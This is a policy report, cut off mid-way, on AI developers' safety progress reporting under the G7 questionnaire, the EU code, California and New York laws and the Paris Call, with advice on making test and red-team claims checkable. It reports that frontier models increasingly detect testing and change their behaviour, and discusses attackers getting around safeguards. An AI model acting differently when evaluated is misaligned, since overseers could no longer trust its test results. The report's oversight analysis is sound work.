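# Company progress reporting under AI governance codes: what should be disclosed and how reports are verified

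## What company progress reports are and why codes ask for them

A company progress report is an AI developer's recurring account of how far it has carried out its safety commitments since the last report. Governments and international bodies ask for these reports under governance codes, which are published sets of commitments on AI safety. Companies sign some codes voluntarily, and others are backed by law. Most codes concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. As of December 2026, most of these companies' disclosures are still self-reports, meaning that nobody outside the company has checked their content.

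### Who holds the evidence

A developer knows what data it trained a model on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but outsiders mostly do not. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, lists this gap among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. The gap is hard to close from outside because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few outsiders could rebuild one to check the developer's account. Companies also run models internally that are more capable than the ones the public can use. Developers have good reasons to withhold some information, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure. But they can also withhold it to hide their use of unlicensed training data, and outsiders can't tell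 which reason applies.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major AI developers in 2024. They averaged 31% for openness about mitigations (measures meant to lower a risk, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests) and 15% for openness about the effects of their models once in use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, discusses those scores alongside the records of two older industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with fair accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. These cases show that firms have misled the public about evidence they held privately. They leave open whether any AI developer is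 doing so, and an outsider reading a safety report today has little way to tell.

### Three documents, one commitment

AI companies describe their safety work in three kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's standing statement of which dangers it tests for, what results would count as dangerous and what it promises to do in response. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one. A transparency report, usually titled a "system card" or "model card", comes out with a new model, describes it and summarises its risk assessment. In a progress report, a company reviews what it promised and accounts for what it did over a period of time.

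Suppose a company has committed to having outsiders test its new models. The invented entries below show what it might write in each document.

| Document | When it appears | Entry on outside testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Once, with occasional revisions | "Before each major release, an independent organisation will test the model for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities." |
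| Transparency report | With each new model | "An outside laboratory tested this model for two weeks before release and found no dangerous capability." |
| Progress report | At regular intervals | "Since our last report we released four models. Outsiders tested three. The fourth went out untested because our tester had no staff free. We have since hired a second one." |

Only the last entry gives a count out of a total. A reader could collect every transparency report and count the outside tests, but would miss models that the company uses only internally and would have to guess why a test was missing.

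Something like the fourth model has happened. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) says Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. If regular progress reports had been required, each company would have had to explain for itself why it had not yet given access.

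Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publishes all three documents. Its standing framework is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4. It publishes system cards with new models. Every three to six months it also issues a Risk Report, which must state where its mitigations departed from the description in the previous report, which models it used internally between reports, and which of its published safety goals it missed. It posts shorter updates in a public log. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) recorded there that it had met two goals, including one to launch a set of ambitious research projects, and had replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

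In an older log entry, from October 2024, Anthropic reported the results of a review of its own compliance. Among other lapses, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and in its new policy it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. This candour is useful, but the entry is purely a self-report. Anthropic itself found the lapses, assessed them and changed the rule, and readers have only its word for each step.

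Titles are a poor guide to what kind of report a document is. Google's *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) describes how the company applies its AI Principles to products and research. It is harder to tell whether a company has fulfilled broad principles than whether it has kept specific promises. Bengio and colleagues use "transparency report" for an account of a company's risk management as a whole. It is safer to classify a document by whether it covers a model or a period than by its title.

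### Claim, evidence, check, consequence

An outsider can rely on a company's progress report only if four conditions are met. The company must make claims specific enough to be proven false, and it must supply evidence for them. Someone other than the company must check the claims against the evidence, and the company must face consequences if a claim is false.

A company might claim that outsiders tested three of its four models. The evidence might be the testers' contracts, the dates when they had access, and their own write-ups. A checker would compare these with the company's release records, mainly to look for a fifth model that the company left out. If the claim proved false, the consequence could range from a public correction to a fine.

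*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) takes a similar test from political theory, the scholar Mark Bovens's three conditions for accountability: others can observe the conduct, a competent body can require the actor to justify it, and that body can impose consequences. The four links split the first condition in two because companies reporting on AI often publish their claims without the evidence.

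One recent case had the first three links in place but very little of the fourth. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, automating research and development was very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section with access to unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, which does not mean that the risk is high. On the page that accompanies the review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report. Because the framework is voluntary, the review could achieve little more than a correction.

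Reports do not always get an outside review. Anthropic's framework requires one in two situations. One is when a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research to a high degree and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body in the company's governance structure, asks for a review. The blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not asked for a review of the August 2026 report.

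### How codes came to ask for reports

In July 2023 the US government announced voluntary commitments by seven American companies. The sixth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is the reporting promise. Companies undertook to publish a report for every significant new public model release, covering:

- the safety evaluations they had conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities where disclosure would be responsible;
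- limitations in performance that affect what the model is fit for;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing.

Under the first commitment, the companies also promised to disclose their safety procedures and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) in these reports. The promises applied only to models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023.

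All of this concerns single models at release. The companies did not promise to report later on whether they had kept their other commitments, such as protecting unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). The commitments also left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, as an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023) pointed out. The White House called them only a first step towards binding obligations.

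In October 2023 the G7 countries followed with the Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, and they later added a reporting questionnaire to it.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024 with 16 companies as signatories, went further on publication. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Companies were also to explain publicly any later changes to their approach and the reasons for them. In the seventh commitment, they promised "public transparency on the implementation" of the earlier ones. They could withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information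 out of proportion to the benefit to society, but were still to share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. In the eighth, they agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it.

The seventh commitment is an early form of the progress report, since it concerns what a company has done about its promises. It set no reporting interval or format, so a company could reasonably think that a few paragraphs in a system card were enough. The eighth commitment includes the words "if at all", so a company can satisfy it by writing that no outsider takes part. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks. They said this was because the frameworks are new, public information is scarce and there is no standardised external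 audit.

In July 2025, the European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. California made publishing safety frameworks a legal duty with SB 53 in 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

### What reporting is supposed to achieve

Lawmakers want reports partly because they do not yet know what to legislate. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as an attempt to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Under the law, companies disclose their practices and the reasoning behind them, and government bodies gain powers to verify what they are told. Bommasani and colleagues add that a government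 which knows what developers already do can see whether it needs further rules and where to direct its limited enforcement staff. This assumes that the reports are true. If they are, and they show that every developer already has outsiders test its models, then a law requiring such tests would change little.

Reporting might also change how companies compete. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Publishing reports could offset some of that loss, because buyers, journalists and prospective staff can see which companies do more. Anthropic lists "example-setting" among the ways it hopes to influence the rest of the industry. There is little evidence for this effect. Twelve companies did publish frameworks after Seoul, but they had a deadline agreed with governments, which explains their publication at least as well as rivalry does.

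The argument that reporting strengthens internal discipline has somewhat more support, though most of it comes from the companies. Safety work needs staff and money from teams with commercial deadlines, and Anthropic writes that its published list of safety goals is meant as a "forcing function" for work that would otherwise lose out. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company does not treat the goals as hard commitments, though it expects a missed goal to reflect poorly on it. Companies that answered the G7 questionnaire reported similar gains to its organisers, including better internal coordination, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, but these companies had volunteered to take part.

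### The objection that disclosure replaces safety

If a rule requires only a report, a company can release a dangerous model, describe the danger accurately and still comply. Critics of reporting regimes have worried about this from the start, and California's legislation shows why. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the much narrower SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to ensure safety.

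A mild disclosure rule can use up the political will for a stricter one, and tobacco is a precedent. Bommasani and colleagues recount that when US regulation arrived in 1966, it required a one-line warning on cigarette packets, which the companies had lobbied for instead of anything stronger.

Similarly, a company can add reporting to its own framework while dropping a commitment. Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports in the same 2026 revision in which it stopped promising to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what its competitors did. Its reason, which may well be sound, is that a careful developer that pauses alone may simply let careless ones take the lead.

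Defenders of reporting concede much of this. Bommasani and colleagues treat transparency as a means to accountability that often falls short without independent verification. Rost doubts that even verification would be enough for the most capable systems. In Rost's view, disclosure works when overseers could understand a system if they had access to it. COMPAS, a statistical tool that US courts use in sentencing, is such a system, because its method is a trade secret that a court could order disclosed. Frontier models can detect that someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so full access to a model and its training records may not show how it will act in use. Rost's wider theory rests on one analyst's ratings of six cases, and Rost offers it as a hypothesis. The observation about testing has broader support, since Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish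 tests from real use.

A company can report its test results honestly and still be wrong about its model, which is a strong reason not to treat a clean result as proof of safety. This problem affects reports of conduct much less. However capable the model is, an outsider can check whether the company hired outside testers, gave them the access it had promised and fixed what they found, because these are facts about people, contracts and dates.

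## Choosing who must report, to whom and how often

Before drafting questions, an official who wants progress reports from AI developers has to decide whether reporting will be voluntary or compulsory, and whether it will cover every company that uses AI or only the handful that train the largest models. The official also has to decide whether companies will publish their reports or send them to a regulator in confidence, answer set questions or write freely, and report once a year or with every new model. Governments have tried most of these options since 2024, and some of the drawbacks are now fairly clear.

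### What speaks for each option

A voluntary scheme needs no legislation, and it can reach companies in countries that would never pass a law. But a company with little to show can stay out without penalty, so the reports cover only companies that choose to take part.

A compulsory scheme also covers companies that wouldn't report voluntarily, but legislatures tend to pass modest versions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding US state bills on frontier AI failed, while bills close to existing industry practice became law. Such a law requires little that careful companies weren't already doing, but it prevents them from quietly stopping and holds careless companies to the same practices.

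One company can make both kinds of promise. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a framework for complying with California's SB 53 and other rules, and a separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that sets out what the company thinks best practice should be. An analyst should check which document a promise appears in, because only the compliance framework is backed by a statute.

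Lawmakers usually decide which companies must report by the computing power used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. This threshold is convenient because a developer knows the number before anyone has tested the model. It is only a rough guide to danger, though, since better methods let companies build equally capable models with less computing. Some laws add a revenue threshold to spare small firms, but this would also exempt a company with wealthy investors and no sales, however powerful its model. Broader schemes also cover deployers, the companies that use AI models in their own business. Deployers see how people use a system, which its developer may not.

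Anyone can check a public report, including rivals, journalists and former staff. But the company knows that competitors and attackers will read it too, so it leaves out its weak spots. A confidential report to a regulator can include them, though everyone else then has to trust that the regulator has enough staff to read it carefully and is willing to act.

When companies all answer the same set questions, readers can compare the answers and see which are missing. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs the G7's reporting scheme, now asks every participant about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. From the answers, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 20 of the 26 organisations building or deploying agents report specific practices for identifying the risks. Free-text reports can't support such a count, because a company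 that doesn't mention a practice may still have it. But set questions go out of date, and none may fit a company with unusual arrangements.

A report due at each release arrives when the public starts to bear the risk, but it misses models that companies do not release. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its periodic risk report that it had built an unreleased model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A rule tied only to releases would not have required that disclosure. A yearly report also covers unreleased models and company-wide promises, but much can change in this industry within a year. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that developers produce both a system card for each new covered model or major new capability and a risk report at least every six months.

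### The G7 questionnaire

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct lists 11 actions for organisations developing advanced AI, but it gave outsiders no way to know whether a company had carried them out. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code.

The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it with 20 organisations from 10 countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Besides AI developers, the group included start-ups, academic bodies and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing. The planned next steps were to compare the draft with existing reporting schemes so that companies would not have to answer the same questions twice, build an online form, and create a brand to make participants recognisable.

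The scheme opened on 7 February 2025, and Inside Global Tech's *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (2025) gives 15 April as the date for first reports. The questions fall under seven themes, which between them cover the code's 11 actions:

1. identifying and evaluating risks;
2. managing risks and keeping information secure;
3. reporting publicly on advanced AI systems;
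4. governing the organisation and handling incidents;
5. authenticating content and tracing where it came from;
6. research and investment in safety;
7. advancing human and global interests, for example through digital literacy.

Most of the original questions were open. The first one in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* asked how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks, with a blank space for the answer. A few were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. With so little structure, companies put in very different amounts of effort. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, list reports of between 9 and 60 pages, with Anthropic's at 10 and Microsoft's at 60 (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process). Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels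 effect’?*, also attributes the wide variation between reports partly to the unstructured form.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out what happens to a report:

1. An organisation based in an eligible jurisdiction answers every question.
2. It attests that all the information is accurate and true to the best of its knowledge at the time.
3. The OECD checks that the organisation is eligible, the answers complete and the links working, but does not assess the substance.
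4. The OECD publishes the report in full. If the organisation has also committed to the code of conduct, its name and logo appear under the HAIP Brand.
5. The organisation reports again within 12 months. The OECD may ask it for further submissions in between.

The attestation covers honesty, not correctness, so a company that mistakenly believes its security is good can say so and still attest truthfully.

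Full publication also limits what companies disclose. The OECD redacts nothing and tells organisations to leave out confidential information, so a report contains only what the company is willing to let its rivals read. The OECD may ask for unpublished supporting information, but otherwise its staff see only the published report.

Published accounts of the first round disagree about its size, and the dates in the OECD's public list show why. The OECD had published 19 reports by 23 April 2025, the number given in its *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The twentieth, from the Canadian firm TELUS Digital, followed on 28 May. The OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management* gives 20, though it places all of them in April. Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA and Infosys filed between October and December, bringing the total to 25, the number in the OECD's *Hiroshima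 AI Reporting Framework*. Bogen and colleagues list 24, omitting Infosys, whose report appeared on 29 December, about three weeks before their study.

### Version 2.0 and who has filed under it

The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026, which it describes as simpler and more structured, with a particular focus on small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). The main change is that the form separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can concentrate on the questions relevant to its role. This helps organisations such as RATP, the Paris metro operator, which has since filed a report and would have little to report about training a frontier model. Several questions now pair tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and read how each one carries it out.

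More than 50 organisations had pledged at launch to report under the new version. The OECD encouraged them to file by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next analytical review. Its staff have since published first findings from 31 reports submitted between June and September. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* gives 15 January 2027 as the cut-off for a forthcoming analytical report.

The pledges turned out to be a poor guide to who would file. By 30 November 2026 the public list kept by the OECD showed 35 reports dated 2026, and only about 20 of the organisations that had pledged were among them. Among the leading developers:

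- OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere pledged and filed.
- Anthropic, which reported in 2025, was missing from the launch list of pledges but filed anyway.
- Google, which also reported in 2025, probably pledged and filed.
- Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI pledged but had not filed.
- Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, neither pledged nor filed in either year.

The uncertainty about Google comes from gaps in the OECD's lists. In the list of reports, one American entry from the second quarter of 2026 has no company name. The name is also missing from a report dated 18 April 2025, the same date as Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The launch list of pledges is alphabetical and is missing one name between Fujitsu and H Company, where Google would appear. The most likely explanation is that the OECD's website fails to display Google's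 name.

Companies have also missed the yearly schedule, and none of those that filed in April 2025 renewed within 12 months. For example, OpenAI's two reports appeared on 15 April 2025 and 2 October 2026. The redesign probably explains much of this delay, since the new form did not open until the end of May. It doesn't explain Amazon's delay. Amazon's only report dates from 31 October 2025, so under its own rules the OECD could already remove the company from the brand page.

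### The EU code and its confidential reports

The EU's Code of Practice is one way to meet the AI Act's legal duties for every company that provides a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk". According to CSIS, the computing threshold for this class is lower than the one in the US state laws, and the EU can also designate smaller models directly.

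Companies send their reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the sequence. After telling the Commission that a model meets the threshold, a company has four weeks to confirm its safety framework, and it must do so at least two weeks before the model goes on sale. Within five business days of confirming the framework, it gives the AI Office a complete, unredacted copy. Before release, it also submits a Model Report on the risks it found, the measures it took and any external evaluations (tests by people outside the company). It updates this report as the risks change.

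The code also requires something close to a progress report. At least once a year after a model reaches the market, the company must assess whether its framework is still adequate and has been followed. The assessment must explain any breach, its correction, and the plan for avoiding possible future breaches.

The public sees very little of this reporting. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when needed to reduce risk, and they need not do so for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". The EU therefore gets detail that no company would publish, and outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office has received a thorough Model Report.

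As of September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The list does not include Meta or the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

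A company that hasn't signed the EU code is still bound by the Act for any model it provides in the EU. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, though models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Non-signatories must show compliance in some other way, and the Commission says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty. This gives companies a reason to sign that the G7 scheme lacks. Ignoring the G7 questionnaire has no legal consequences for Meta, but its refusal to sign the EU code leaves it with a less certain way of meeting its duties under the Act.

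Companies that complete the EU's paperwork have already done much of the G7's. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports a mapping by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, which found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 of the G7 questionnaire deal with matters that the EU rules also cover. CeSIA judged 58% of those questions, or a little under half of the questionnaire, to be strongly or partly aligned with the EU rules. A signatory could reuse its EU evidence for these questions and publish the parts it is willing to show.

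### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, classifies companies by training compute and revenue (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026). A "frontier developer" has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including those of its affiliates.

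Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report must include at least the model's release date, output types and intended uses, and a way for users to contact the company. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, review it every year and update it within 30 days of a material change.

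A start-up with revenues of $80 million that trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations would therefore have to publish a short report but not a framework. A company with revenues of $5 billion whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations would have to publish neither. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and may recommend changes, which is sensible because a fixed threshold can quickly stop matching the models that matter.

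Some information goes to the state instead of the public. SB 53 requires large developers to send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report to the office. This requirement is the closest SB 53 comes to periodic progress reporting, and it partly closes the gap that release-based reports leave, but a company that makes no such assessment has nothing to summarise. Frontier developers must also notify the office of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

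New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it follows California's law closely. It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and also requires a public framework, a report with each model and regular summaries to the state. CSIS notes that New York differs in giving companies 72 hours to report an incident.

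Lawmakers in New York and California considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the idea. The first version of New York's bill included the requirement, which met fierce opposition. California legislators added it in July 2025 and removed it from the final text. Both states require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, although Illinois has since required independent audits.

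A federal law could also override both laws. The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court.

### The Paris Call

The newest pledge is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a voluntary international declaration on advanced AI that came out of a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France on 9 November 2026. Developers that signed it undertake to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to set up ways to shut their models down, including during training and internal use.

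The declaration's most useful provision on reporting is an agreement to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository. If someone builds the repository, readers could for the first time compare test results from several developers in one place. The declaration doesn't specify who should build it or by when, how often companies must report, or which models count. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported CeSIA's criticism that the declaration lacks teeth.

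Accounts differ on who signed. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Both accounts include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China.

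### The schemes compared

| | Binding? | Who reports | Who reads the reports | Form | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G7 framework, version 2.0 | No | Any eligible organisation that develops or deploys AI | Everyone | Set questions by role, with tick-boxes and free text | Yearly |
| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | Signatories with the most advanced models | The AI Office; the public gets summaries only when needed to reduce risk | Company's own text on topics set by the code | Before each release, with updates; yearly framework assessment |
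| California SB 53 | Yes | Developers above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Everyone for frameworks and model reports; the state for risk summaries | Company's own text on topics set by law | With each model; yearly framework review; summaries every three months by default |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Same thresholds as California | Everyone for frameworks and model reports; the state for risk summaries | Company's own text on topics set by law | With each model; regular summaries |
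| Paris Call | No | Companies that signed | Everyone, for non-sensitive findings | Standardised format, not yet designed | No interval |

A voluntary reporting scheme has to trade off how much it asks of companies against how many take part. The G7 scheme has favoured wider participation. After the OECD simplified the form and opened it further to deployers, the number of reports rose from 25 in 2025 to 35 in the first eleven months of 2026. Ten of the 35 came from France, which had no participants in 2025 and held the G7 presidency when version 2.0 came out. This suggests that government encouragement mattered at least as much as the simpler form. The number of frontier developers taking part hardly changed. Cohere joined, Amazon has not yet returned, and Meta and xAI are still absent.

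The EU asks for far more, yet nearly all the leading Western developers have signed its code, because a company that refuses to sign still has to comply with the law. Where reporting is compulsory, demanding questions lose votes in the legislature rather than participants, as happened with compulsory outside evaluation in California and New York.

Sorting companies into tiers can keep a small firm's limits from determining what a frontier developer has to answer. California does this with its revenue threshold, and the OECD does it with separate questions for each role. If the aim is to prevent catastrophe, putting hard questions to about ten companies is more useful than putting easy ones to several hundred, and the law should require those ten to answer. A short voluntary form makes more sense if the aim is to get ordinary businesses into the habit of writing down how they manage AI.

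## Deciding what a report must contain and what may be withheld

An outsider needs nine things from a report on a frontier model: the risk threshold, the test, the result, the mitigations, the security of the model's weights, the company's own use of the model, any incidents, who approved the release, and what has changed since the last report. A rule that requires these topics must also specify the detail that makes each answer checkable, because a company could otherwise cover each one vaguely.

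### Thresholds, tests and results

The best guide to that detail is STREAM, a checklist for reporting benchmarks (fixed sets of scored questions or tasks) that measure a model's dangerous chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 questions cover the danger the benchmark relates to, how the testers built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, the model's score, how that score compares with human experts or another baseline, and how the company interpreted the result. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for honestly reporting a poor benchmark.

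Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three company reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the questions are alternatives to each other, which leaves 23 to meet. Between them, the reports met 16 of these in part or in full and missed the other seven. OpenAI's report alone met 11 of the 20 questions that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19. These models are now old, and the researchers' impression was that reports were becoming more detailed. But they had picked three of the more detailed reports of the time, so the gaps are a fair guide to what companies leave out when no rule requires disclosure.

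A risk threshold is the level of ability at which a company considers a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, is a good example of how to report one because it tells readers which threshold the model reached and what that implies. It says that Astra reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

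Companies more often report that a model has stayed below a threshold, which is harder to check. The report then has to state what result would have put the model above the threshold, and the company should have written this down before the test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet both Californian and EU rules, describes preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but the final decision is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. That is defensible, since no single test settles the matter, but an outsider can't work out from the scores what OpenAI ought to have concluded. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues studied stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion. The researchers suggest that companies publish in advance an example set of results that would signal substantially higher risk, while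 staying free to revise it.

The report should give the exact version of the model tested, the safeguards that were active, the tools and computing time the model had, and the number of attempts. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability, that it refused to answer, or that the testers didn't try very hard to draw the ability out. A company that tests a model only with safeguards on can make it look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a way around them. None of the three reports fully described how testers tried to draw out the model's abilities.

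The format of the questions can hide a change in ability. OpenAI's o3 report included the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably reached its ceiling and so did not show the improvement. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but few readers would have guessed how the format could affect the comparison.

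A score also needs a margin of error and a comparison. Google's report gave margins of error for its virology scores but left out how human experts do on the test, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports gave the expert scores without the margins. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's six results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, although the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, which makes the model look better by comparison. Google's own chart compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not that it was at expert level.

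Margins of error matter most for short tests. One of Anthropic's private benchmarks had 33 questions. If a model scored 60% on a test that short, the margin would be about 17 points either way, so a rise to 70% in the next report could easily be chance.

### Showing that mitigations work

Testing how dangerous a model could be is a separate job from testing how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal document for each, a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. An advisory group reviews both before recommending whether to release the model.

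Companies describe their work on safeguards by activity ("we ran 40 tests"), output ("we fixed 12 faults") or outcome ("attacks now succeed less often"). Activities are the easiest to verify, because tests leave logs and invoices, but all 40 tests may have been trivial. The number of faults fixed means little without the number found, since fixing 12 of 200 is much worse than fixing 12 of 13, and it also rises when a company looks harder for faults. The public cares about outcomes, but a reader can't interpret an outcome without knowing the activity behind it. A rule should therefore require companies to report outcomes together with the work that produced them.

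Suppose a company attacks its own model 100 times in March and gets a dangerous answer 40 times. In September, after adding new safeguards, it attacks the model another 100 times and gets 12 dangerous answers. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop. If the attacks are independent, the true fall in their success rate is probably between 16 and 40 percentage points. But this shows progress only if the company used the same attacks and the same effort in both months.

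Suppose that specialists with a week each made the March attacks, and ordinary staff with an afternoon made the September ones. The difference in results would then reflect the attackers more than the safeguards. Reusing the same 100 prompts doesn't fully solve the problem, because the company may have trained the model to refuse exactly those prompts. It is better to keep the old version and have the same people, with the same hours, attack both versions with fresh prompts. If they succeed 45 times against the March version and 30 times against the September one, the safeguards have improved by 15 points instead of 28.

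The report should also give the number of attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt has an independent 12% chance of success, someone who tries ten times has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure will differ, but a low success rate per attempt can still leave a system poorly protected against an attacker who keeps trying.

With this in mind, consider a sentence that could appear in almost any company's report: "Our safeguards against biological misuse are robust." Nobody could show it to be false. An invented replacement might read:

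> In September 2026, six outside testers with biology degrees spent 40 hours each trying to get Model X, as released and with all safeguards on, to answer 50 dangerous questions about biological weapons. We had not used the questions in training. Two biologists judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. The testers got usable answers to 3 questions. In March, testers with the same qualifications and hours got 14 from our previous model. We had decided beforehand to delay the release if testers got usable answers to more than 5 questions.

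An outsider with access to the model could repeat this test and get a different result. An official could ask for the testers' contracts, their logs and the dated note that set the limit at 5. The claim is also narrower than the original because it covers only one kind of attacker, given 40 hours. A reader worried about a better-equipped group can see that the company has not tested for one.

### Security, internal use, incidents and decisions

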